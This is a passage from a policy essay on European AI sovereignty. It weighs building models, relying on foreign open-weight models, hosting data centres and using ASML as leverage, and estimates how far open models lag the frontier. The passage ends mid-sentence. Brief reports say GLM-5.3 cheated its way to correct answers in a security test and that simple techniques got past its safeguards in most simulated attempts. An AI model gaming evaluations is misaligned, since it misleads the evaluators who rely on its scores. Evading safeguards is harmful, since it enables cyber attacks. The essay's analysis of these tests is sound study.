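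Suppose a regional health service would save €10 million a year on paperwork with the best free model and €8 million with a European one. If the hospitals can choose, they will use the free model, and the European one will save them nothing. If the government makes them use the European model, they will save €2 million a year less than they could have, even though the ministry that paid for it could report €8 million in savings.

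The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Let *F* be the value a user gets from the best free model, *E* the value from the European one, *S* any separate benefit of having built it in Europe, and *C* the cost. With users free to choose, the programme is worth its cost when

max(*E* − *F*, 0) + *S* > *C*,

where the first term is added up over all users and tasks. For general-purpose work that term is at or near zero today, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and even the much smaller DeepSeek V4.1-Flash do better than Large 4 on general tests. A test score is not a value in euros, and for sorting letters a weaker model may do as well as a stronger one. But then *E* equals *F*, and the public has paid for a second copy of something it already had.

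Free foreign models will also keep improving while a European team trains its own. A consortium that wins funding this winter and delivers in eighteen months will compete with the free models of mid-2028, and it is discouraging how quickly Ergo overtook Large 4.

Instead of training a model from nothing, a government could pay to fine-tune the best free model on European material. Some of the public computing time used to train TildeOpen might have gone into teaching a stronger foreign model better Latvian. A programme could test whether this works as well by first spending a small part of its budget on fine-tuning, and train its own model only if the result fell short.

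The sum over users and tasks matters because the answer varies among them. *E* may well exceed *F* for a language that the Chinese and American developers neglect. The floor also depends on which models an organisation will accept. A ministry that refuses Chinese models has Ergo or Nvidia's Nemotron as its floor. One that also refuses American models has only European ones, so a better European model is worth a great deal to it.

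All the other benefits go into *S*, including a supplier under European law, the ability to make a successor, and the research that Cyron and Jitsev want public science to do. The floor does not reduce these benefits, but it means Europe can have a good model without paying for its own. Supporters of building who accept this have to show that *S* alone is worth the cost.

### Why downloading is a stronger case than renting

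Before open-weight models came close to the frontier, people who opposed building European models mostly argued that American companies made the best ones, so Europeans should buy access to them like any other import and put their effort into applications. That advice left customers exposed to everything Mensch complains about in closed models.

In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks a recent variant of this advice, in which America supplies the models and Europe the factories. She argues that profits go to the party with more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. Once a manufacturer has built one company's model into its systems and runs it on the accompanying cloud, the manufacturer has no alternative, and in her view no contract will protect it for long. She points to the app stores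 and search engines on which European companies built their businesses in the hope of fair terms. She also doubts that trade secrets fed into the model would stay on site.

These are serious objections to renting, but most of them are much weaker if the manufacturer runs a downloaded model on its own servers. If it doesn't want to run the hardware, several hosting companies can offer the same open model and compete on price, whereas the owner of a closed model decides who may sell it. A company can also rent the best American model for its hardest work and keep a free one ready, which gives it the alternative that Caffarra thinks it lacks. She notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap and that Europeans are adopting them, and adds that those who promote the American partnership prefer not to mention the Chinese ones.

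Part of her warning still applies. A factory that has spent three years tailoring its software to Kimi will have to do a lot of work to switch to another model, even though Moonshot cannot charge it for staying. The alternative helps only companies that have tested a second model before they need it.

### What if the free models stop coming?

The case so far depends on developers continuing to release good open models. Alibaba has already kept its flagship model closed, and the Chinese or US government could restrict the rest. If that happened, Europeans could keep using the best open model released by then, because nobody can take back the copies, but they would fall further behind the leaders with every new closed release.

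The harm from losing access to new foreign models would depend on how fast Europe could start building its own again. If a European team could produce a decent model within a year, the sensible policy would be to wait and spend the money only if the free models stopped coming. Waiting would be risky if the teams had dispersed and rebuilding took five years.

Nicole Lemke, a policy researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise builds on itself, in a region's model capabilities, its people and its skill at judging AI systems. She thinks Europe doesn't need to win the race to train ever larger models, but does need "enough technical depth in models and hardware" to keep its advantage in applying them. If she is right, the division of labour that von der Leyen and Snabe propose is less stable than it looks, because a region that stops building models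 gradually gets worse at choosing, testing and adapting those built elsewhere.

The Commission's other ambitions would suffer. Von der Leyen wants to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace the frontier", and to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models and on early warning of dangers. European officials will need people who can tell whether a laboratory's account of its own model is credible, and such people are hard to recruit in a region where nobody trains large models. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, warned in August that Europe risked being caricatured as a spectator that sends its highly qualified workers abroad, and he complained of the high cost of imported AI. Free weights help with the cost but do nothing to keep researchers in Europe.

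Lemke's claim is plausible, but she made it without evidence in a short comment to journalists, and Legora's business suggests that a company can apply models well without having trained one. Free weights also give engineers an inexpensive way to get much of the relevant practice. An engineer who fine-tunes Kimi, looks for hidden flaws in it and keeps it running for thousands of users learns a good deal about large models, but not how to train one from scratch. A region that wanted to keep that skill would have to train models of some size regularly. Lemke's reasoning doesn't imply that these models must be the best in the world, and a project on the scale of Soofi S might preserve a fair part of the knowledge.

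Thomas Bolander, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, doubts that Europe has already lost. He told Ritzau that it is dangerous not to control the whole chain, and that he expects many more breakthroughs in algorithms, which could lead to stronger models that use less energy. If he is right, Flyverbom's forecast of ruinous cost is too gloomy. But Chinese and American developers would use the same breakthroughs, and any who still published their weights would pass the gains on to Europe for free. To benefit as a builder, Europe would need a team already at work that could put a breakthrough into a training run within weeks.

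## Positions in between: compute, leverage and keeping the ability to build

Some people think Europe doesn't have to choose between building a frontier model and relying on foreign ones. Puel (2026), in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, looks for a third way between the illusion of complete technological sovereignty and resignation to being a vassal. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI*, "true sovereignty is not about ownership, but about leverage and choice." Those who share this view mostly expect the best models to stay foreign for years and look for ways to stop this dependence from being used against Europe.

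### Making a cut-off hurt both sides

In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* (2026), a response to the American order of June, the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz argues that Europe cannot risk losing access to the best models. By his estimate, the strongest Chinese open-weight model was then five or six months behind, which he considers long enough to lose badly in cyber defence, intelligence or financial trading. He therefore wants Europe to need American companies less and American companies to need Europe more, and he calls the latter reciprocal dependence.

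Needing frontier models less means giving routine work to smaller models that run in Europe. Barczentewicz does this in a legal research system that uses Qwen models with 27 or 35 billion parameters. A frontier model writes the code and tests how well the small models perform. If he lost the frontier model, the system would keep running but would be much harder to improve. He also warns that adapting a small model takes time and expensive expertise, so a frontier model is sometimes cheaper overall despite its higher price.

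He proposes that Europe host American companies' data centres so that the companies need Europe. Demand for compute is growing faster than the United States can build, so Europe could offer sites if it grants permits and grid connections quickly. The companies would then serve both American and European customers from Europe. He argues that a cut-off would then harm Americans directly, which should deter Washington more than the loss of foreign revenue.

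That last step is weaker than it looks. The US government can forbid companies to sell a model to Europeans while their servers in Sweden go on working for customers in Ohio. Americans would suffer only if Europe retaliated, for example by cutting the power. The June order did hurt Americans, though no European data centre was involved, because Anthropic responded by switching off the two models for all its customers (Nič, 2026, *Evropa a špičková AI*). The harm to Americans may have shortened the suspension, which still lasted eighteen days.

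Hosting is more likely to deter a government that weighs the consequences in advance, say during a trade dispute, than one that reacts in a hurry to a security scare. It also gives Europe none of the four degrees of sovereignty, since the servers, the weights and the next model all stay American.

### Compute in exchange for access

Another group would write the bargain into contracts. In September 2026 Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* with colleagues including Philippe Aghion, former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska. Aghion had also signed The54's open letter about competing and winning. The group plans for a scenario in which AI transforms the economy, science and geopolitics by the end of the decade, faster than any earlier technology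 did. Nič writes that anyone who finds this implausible can put the document aside, although he thinks many of its recommendations, such as faster permits and more experts in government, would be useful anyway.

The group considers guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial. Europe could get it from foreign companies or by developing its own frontier models. The group concentrates on the first option because of "the extremely high costs of a successful European frontier AI project". Nič reports that the estimate behind this is roughly €800 billion for the first three years of a serious attempt to catch up. The group also thinks a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option.

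If that is right, much of what Europe now funds is a mistake. According to the group, customers spend a hundred times as much on American frontier models as on those of Europe's "fast follower". That is a good reason not to expect a model in second or third place to pay for itself. But it is a stronger argument against Mistral's hopes than against a publicly funded team that does research and maintains a fallback model, because such a team doesn't need to win customers from OpenAI.

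The group calls its alternative "compute for access". A host country would offer a company land, a fast permit and electricity. In return, the company would guarantee access to its models on the same terms as customers in its home country, including programmes with restricted entry. The example behind that last clause is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected American partners so that they could prepare their cyber defences. A company that broke the contract would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips, which would go to other users. The company could not move the data centre, which might be worth tens of billions of euros, out of the host country.

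Such a contract binds the company but not its government. If Washington banned exports of a model, the company would obey and break the contract. Europe could then punish it, but would still not have the model. The group also worries that, because chips are scarce, a company that cannot serve everyone may put its domestic customers first. The contract is more useful against this less dramatic danger, because the company has a choice and an expensive penalty could change its mind.

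Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, and five co-researchers are suspicious of such bargains. According to a summary of their report in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, Europe's most consequential dependencies may begin with apparent gifts, such as infrastructure investments and model access agreements, that slowly reduce its capacity to decide for itself. A ministry with guaranteed access to Claude has little reason to maintain an alternative and may have none left after ten years.

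### What 15 per cent would take

The group wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI data centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5% now, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*. Two RAND researchers, Shamir and Negele (2025), had already suggested that target in July 2025, in *RAND Europe’s response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. They proposed that the EU give up on controlling every layer of the technology and aim for "strategic indispensability", meaning enough AI infrastructure on its soil to negotiate for chips and models. Their starting figure, 4.8% for the EU, came from a study that covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers and counted government machines more fully than private ones, so the true share could be noticeably different.

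Stanciuc describes the goal as building three times what exists today, but that would fall far short of a 15% share because world capacity is growing so fast. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about Europe and AI, puts world AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and about 370 by 2031. If developers complete most of their announced projects, Europe would have around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 21 in 2031, which would be just above 5% of that year's world total. A 15% share in 2031 would be about 56 gigawatts, or 28 times Europe's expected capacity at the end of 2026.

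Nobody has yet announced the remaining 35 gigawatts. Shamir and Negele put the cost of Colossus, a large American data centre, at about €6 billion for 300 megawatts. At that price, 35 gigawatts would cost some €700 billion, nearly as much as the group's estimate for a frontier model programme. The plan makes sense only because foreign companies would pay most of this cost.

Public funding on the present scale would make little difference. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion from public budgets and at least €20 billion from investors (ERA Portal Austria, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, 2026). At the Colossus price, the combined €30 billion would buy 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity.

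The companies could also build elsewhere. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. A government in Madrid that demands special access rights is competing with hosts that may ask for less. The leverage would also come late, because large data centres take years to build. Europe 2031 expects most of the additional capacity to come online in 2030 or 2031, even with a decision in 2026. If transformative AI arrives by then, as the group fears, Europe would have little extra bargaining power when the group thinks it would need it most.

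Hosting could still be worthwhile for the money. A megawatt-hour of electricity cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025, and the European Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *Tomorrow’s market today* that the newest AI chips could turn it into about $8,540 of rental revenue at Amazon's list prices. Most of that revenue goes to whoever owns the chips, but the host country gets construction work, taxes and an electricity customer.

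### Would Europe dare to use ASML?

Schnitzer's group also wants an alliance of willing member states to use the bottlenecks that Europe already controls, above all ASML. The Dutch company is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 forecasts that the supply of these machines will be the main limit on the growth of AI compute, so nobody can expand quickly without ASML. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* dates American interest in the company to 2018, when US officials began lobbying the Dutch government to stop exports of the machines to China. Washington needed Dutch consent then, and some analysts conclude that Europe has leverage because it can refuse.

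Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* sets out two difficulties with using ASML as leverage. Export control is a national power under EU law, so the leverage belongs to the Netherlands, and an alliance of willing states could not use it without the Dutch. The Netherlands would also find it much harder to replace American markets and components than the United States would to do without Dutch consent. Washington can act alone under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology.

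Events this autumn support the second point. The MATCH Act, a bill backed by both American parties, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, which puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that relays reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, describes the Dutch response. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that the government opposed the bill's reach beyond American borders and was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop it. If the bill passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU. The government does not seem confident in its leverage if it plans to ask for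 leniency first.

An embargo would also work slowly. The US government can cut off Europeans' access to a model within hours, but if ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers would keep producing on the machines they have and run short only when they tried to expand. A halt to servicing would hurt sooner. In either case, much of the harm would fall on chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea rather than on the US, and those chipmakers also make the chips that European data centres need.

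Europe's dependence on American chip designers is the main reason to doubt both kinds of leverage. A data centre in France keeps running if Nvidia stops deliveries, but it can't expand, and its chips age. The 35 missing gigawatts would run almost entirely on American-designed processors, so Washington could stop Europe from acquiring the leverage. European governments seem to know this. Barczentewicz notes that member states agreed to join a US-led chip alliance and buy American AI chips in the same week that the Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act to protect sensitive public work from foreign interference.

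ASML still gives Europe some leverage in negotiations where both sides expect to keep trading. It gives Washington a reason to sell Europe more chips or include it in programmes like Glasswing. Europe 2031 describes a scenario in which Europe uses ASML in much this way. Doing so takes persistence and some unity, and Europe's record is poor. By the Tony Blair Institute's count, governments and EU institutions have carried out 11% of the nearly 400 recommendations in Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

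### Public models and a joint model with partners

Supporters of public AI want governments to pay for models, data and compute that anyone may use, much as they pay for roads. Germany's Soofi S and Switzerland's Apertus are early examples. These models do more to preserve Europe's research and engineering skills than to secure its access to strong AI, because all of them so far are much weaker than the best foreign models.

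The gigafactories are supposed to supply the compute, but they may suit this purpose badly. According to a paper by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, only the leading AI laboratories generate enough work to fill such a site, and Europe has one, Mistral. The alternative is to serve many clients with small or moderate needs, such as universities and national language projects. However, the call for bids requires a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out. An operator that has to support itself will prefer the customers who pay most, and those are unlikely to be public projects.

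Europe could also share the cost with other countries. CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative* proposes that Europe and like-minded partners pool resources to reach the scale that frontier development requires. The gigafactories would provide the compute, a separate EU strategy would open up data not yet used for training, and a European research scheme would coordinate the scientists. Experts consulted by the EU's AI Office also saw an opportunity in working with trusted partners that face similar constraints, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

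Partners would help, but probably not enough for Europe to match the leaders. If Britain, Canada, Japan and others paid half of the €800 billion, Europe's half would still be more than €130 billion a year. By comparison, the public share of all seven gigafactories is €10 billion in total. Pooling looks more promising for a model that stays some months behind the frontier. The Commission is already trying a smaller version of this pooling inside the EU. In February it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund a single project (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026), and Domyn's consortium won in June.

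A joint model would also make Europe dependent on its partners. They would all have to agree on where to keep the weights, who may sell the model and what happens if one government considers it too dangerous to share. Publishing the weights would settle much of this, since every partner would hold a copy that the others could not withdraw, but countries that had paid nothing would get the model too. So far, von der Leyen has offered Canada and Britain cooperation on evaluating models and warning of dangers, which requires far less trust than building a model together.

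### Continuing to train someone else's model

The cheapest of these positions is to keep a European team and enough compute to continue training downloaded foreign weights if new ones are no longer available. The team would start with the best model it has, from any country, and improve it.

The team can add new skills to another developer's model and remove some unwanted behavior. It can continue the original training with new text, so that the model learns about recent events or gets better at Latvian. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek made R1, the model that brought it worldwide attention in January 2025, largely by applying reinforcement learning to its own earlier model, V3. It then used R1's outputs to improve small models from Alibaba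 and Meta. A month later the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on subjects that China censors.

The missing training data sets one of the limits. A model that trains only on new material gradually forgets old material. To prevent this, the team would like to choose the weights *w* that minimise

*N*(*w*) + *k* · *G*(*w*),

where *N* is the model's error on the new material, *G* is its error on everything it learned originally, and *k* expresses how much the team cares about keeping the old abilities. Measuring *G* properly takes the original data. The team can substitute general text of its own, or add a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. Both methods help, but the first protects only what the substitute text happens to cover, and the second also makes it harder to learn anything new.

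The model's design is harder to change. The team can add some parameters or train a smaller copy, but a new generation often has a different internal structure and a much larger first round of training, and the old weights provide neither. This is a technical reason to share Cyron and Jitsev's doubt about updating an old model.

A few per cent of one gigafactory's compute would support a serious team. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 processors, and a single gigafactory should have more than 100,000. The EU's call for bids already lists fine-tuning among the intended uses. AI experts are harder to get. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends that governments hire them at close to industry salaries, because officials cannot carry out the think tank's other proposals without them.

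Cornelißen's advice to be ready to replace a model applies to the team too. When it switches base models, it loses its changes to the old weights but can reuse its training examples and grading software. If it stores copies of several models in Europe, it can move from Kimi to Ergo or Large 4 in weeks. That protects hospitals and ministries if they suddenly lose access to a closed model or if any one open developer changes its licence. If all new releases stopped, Europe's models would still fall further behind every year, but more slowly than without the team.

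The best objection is that continued training, like fine-tuning, does not teach engineers to build a model from scratch, so they would have to learn this just when Europe needed a successor. The same people would therefore also have to train a medium-sized model regularly, which would add to the cost, but by far less than trying to match the frontier would.

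## How far behind the best open-weight models are, and when months matter

Published estimates of how far the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones range from two to ten months, mostly because people use different tests and convert scores into months in different ways. A downloaded copy of Kimi is a good fallback if it is two months behind the best closed model, but a poor one if it is nearly a year behind.

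### Turning scores into months

Analysts usually measure the gap by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a new open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis index. It finds that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. The 3.4 months is the time since closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, and it is a poor measure of how much they have improved since.

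The second method starts from the distance to the leader and divides it by the leader's speed. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with 174. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A model that scores 167 today is 7 points behind, so its lag is

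7 points ÷ 14 points per year = 0.5 years, or six months.

With real scores, the estimated lag can depend on the method and the day it is measured. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. The first closed model above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so matching dates gives a lag of five months. On Kimi's release day the leader was GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.7, and dividing the gap by 14 points a year also gives about five months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and raised the second estimate to nearly seven months.

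The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. If it had scored 150, it would have been matched with GPT-5 from August 2025, and its lag would have been more than eight months. A lag estimated from one model on one index can easily be wrong by several months, so averages over many models are more reliable.

How many months a gap represents also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Growth seems to have accelerated again in 2026. The record rose by about 15 points in the six and a half months from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Fable 5.2 in November, or some 27 points a year. At that rate, a 7-point gap amounts to three months instead of six.

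A faster frontier therefore makes a follower look closer in months without making its model any better. It also means a follower that stays four months behind falls further behind in ability. Four months were worth about 2 points at the pace of 2023, nearly 5 at 14 points a year and 9 at this year's pace. A company choosing a model will care more about the points, since they reflect what the better model can do that the weaker one cannot.

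### What independent testers measured

Epoch AI, which has tracked the gap longest, found in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. From January to May 2026 the average was four months, or 8 points, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, also differ by 8 points. A report by Mozilla also put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

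Two governments run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and keeps some of the tasks secret. It uses the results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain kind, a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91% of them.

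In April 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4, then China's strongest model, to be eight months behind the US frontier, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). When CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 in July, it found the model's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 only on hacking, using short, narrow tasks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps.

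Epoch AI has since looked at two specialised fields, furniture assembly and hacking. *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which models had to reason about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. In hacking, the strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

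| Tester, 2026 | Model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Digital Watch, April | DeepSeek V4 | General, partly secret | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General, partly secret | about 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks and long ones | 4 to 7 |
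| Epoch AI, September | Best open-weight models | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI's earlier, unpublished tests found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so that gap had narrowed by the summer. The autumn figure for GLM-5.3 is no better than the summer figure for GLM-5.2, but the two testers used different tasks. None of these measurements covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores only 3 points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index and is probably closer to the frontier than any model in the table.

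### Why a follower can look closer than it is

In DeepSeek's own comparison, V4 was about as capable as American models released roughly two months earlier, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier* reports both figures and notes that CAISI's set includes tests that outsiders cannot see. Digital Watch adds that V4 did particularly well on two sets of competition mathematics problems, a kind of problem that is easy to find online.

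Public tests favour models that are behind. Once the questions are on the internet, they can end up in the training data, or developers can train on thousands of similar ones. Scores then rise faster than general ability, which the industry calls "benchmaxxing". Developers also choose which results to announce. *How far behind are open models* measured the effect with 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the private ones.

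Kimi K3 went through both kinds of test in July 2026. Moonshot announced it on 16 July with results on 35 benchmarks. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test they gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. The most serious kind of attack makes the target computer run any code the attacker chooses. The strongest American models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

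The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. A small difference in reliability per step can produce this gap. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that finishes one time in ten would get about 93% of the steps right, and a model that finishes six times in ten would get about 98% right. This would also explain why UK AISI found a longer lag for GLM-5.2 on its long tasks than on its short ones.

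The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, and the versions that customers can buy will refuse some of the same work. The simulated network had no defenders. Kimi K3 also got further than GLM-5.2, a Chinese rival only a month older, which reached step 11.

Open-weight models sometimes do well on private tests too. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps a secret set of long office assignments, on which Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5 and scored more than 700 rating points above its predecessor, K2.6. Open-weight models can therefore be far behind at writing attacks but close behind at preparing business reports.

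A score can also be too high because the model cheated. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 got some of its correct answers this way when the security firm Irregular tested it. An evaluator who checks only the final answer would count those as successes. According to *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, finds closed models more robust and more useful in everyday use than open ones with similar scores. He is surprised that the closed models' lead has not grown, given how much more compute their makers have.

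Barczentewicz thinks benchmarks can mislead, so in June he judged GLM-5.2 partly by trying it on programming tasks. He kept Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for everyday use, but expected GLM-5.2 could do most of the same work with more guidance and checking by hand. He guessed it was four or five months behind Opus 4.8, and therefore five or six behind Mythos and Fable. One person's impression is weak evidence, but CAISI and UK AISI reached similar figures a few weeks later with much larger tests.

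### Where Mistral Large 4 stands

On the Artificial Analysis index, the best general measure for Mistral's model, Large 4 scores 26, compared with 32 for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58 for the best closed model. Converting these gaps into months requires an estimate of how fast the best closed models improve on the index. The June scores come from an older and evidently easier version, since GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it and its stronger successor, GLM-5.3, scores only 32 on the new one. On the old version, the best closed models gained about 9 points between March and June, or 3 a month. If they improve at the same rate on the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about one month behind the best closed model and Large 4 about eleven.

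The rate on the new version may well be higher, which would make both lags shorter, but release dates offer another check. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Mistral announced Large 4 nearly two months later, on 6 October. Large 4 scored lower than GLM-5.3, so closed models must have passed Large 4's level no later than they passed GLM-5.3's. If GLM-5.3's general lag is about the same as its lag in hacking, which is six or seven months, Large 4 was at least eight months behind when it appeared. A fair estimate is between eight months and a year.

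Mistral was about that far behind in 2025 as well. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* gives that model, released in May 2025, an ECI score of 133. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that score about eight months earlier, and the leading model when Mistral Medium 3 came out was 14 points ahead, or a year's progress at the usual rate. Keeping the gap about the same while the leaders sped up is an achievement for a much smaller company, but it does not support Mensch's claim that Mistral is a few months from catching up.

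Large 4 does better in some fields than its general score suggests. The Dutch news site IO+ reports that it beat every other open model, as well as GPT-6 Astra, on tests of legal and financial work. It also solved 93% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, a public collection, which was the highest score any open model had achieved. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that involve several business programs, it scored 59.9%. Kimi K3 had led Artificial Analysis's version of that test in July with 53%. IO+ also reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 83.8 for Large 4 and 97.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Those scores can't be on the same scale as 26 and 58, but they also place Large 4 well behind.

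Large 4 is also cheaper. IO+ puts the average cost of a million tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text, at $3.48 for Large 4, $3.65 for GLM-5.3 and $5.00 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. An organisation that pays by use therefore saves a little by choosing the French model over GLM, but gets a somewhat weaker model on general tasks. In April the best models from the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within 2 points of each other on ECI, so a user who lost one of them would have had near equivalents.

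The ranking weakens some arguments for building a European model more than others. A European model meant to match the frontier now has to overtake Moonshot before Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters of staying close have to say whether a year is close enough, and for whom. For general work, a ministry willing to run Kimi gains little from Large 4, which supports those who would spend no public money on a rival. A European team that wanted to continue training an existing model would also do better to start from Kimi than from Large 4, if capability is its main concern. The case for keeping the ability to build hardly suffers, since Large 4 shows that a team in Europe can train a trillion-parameter model from scratch. Mistral's results on legal and financial tasks also give buyers a reason to run their own tests instead of relying on a general index.

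### Work in which a few months cost little

Much office work, such as sorting letters, has a fixed standard, and once a model meets it, a better model adds almost nothing. For this kind of work, a lag only delays when a new task becomes possible.

Suppose an insurer could save €50,000 a month once a model can handle a certain kind of claim. If the best open-weight model reaches that level six months after the best closed one, the insurer has a one-time loss of at most €300,000, and loses that much only if it was ready to start on the first day. Few companies would be ready, because reorganising work around a model takes longer than six months. The insurer could also rent the closed model for the first six months and then move the work to the open-weight model on its own servers.

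The market seems to be dividing along these lines. Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automation (Interconnects, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026). Interconnects has also described a cycle in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and open models then make those tasks much cheaper. For the insurer, most of the money is in the second half of the cycle.

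Barczentewicz gives routine jobs to small models but says that using anything except the frontier for difficult ones would waste his time. If checking a weaker model's work takes a lawyer who bills €200 an hour an extra quarter of an hour a day, that time is worth about €1,000 a month, far more than a subscription to the best model. But nobody loses a contest because of the extra checking, and the firm can measure the cost and decide which model to use.

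### Work in which a few months decide the outcome

Barczentewicz's main argument is about work against an opponent, such as cyber defence. The defender has to protect a large, complicated set of programs and the people who use them, while the attacker needs only one hole. Because AI helps both sides find holes, the defender gains the advantage only by having a clearly better tool than the attacker and using it early enough to find and close the holes first.

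Anthropic organised an effort on this principle. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Defenders who received the model through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The US government's order in June interrupted the work.

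Barczentewicz predicted that month that publicly available models could catch up with Mythos before the end of the year. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it too can build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Barry's measurement suggests it may have been somewhat weaker than Mythos. Even so, the defenders in Glasswing had less than five months before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

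The value of a head start is easy to write down:

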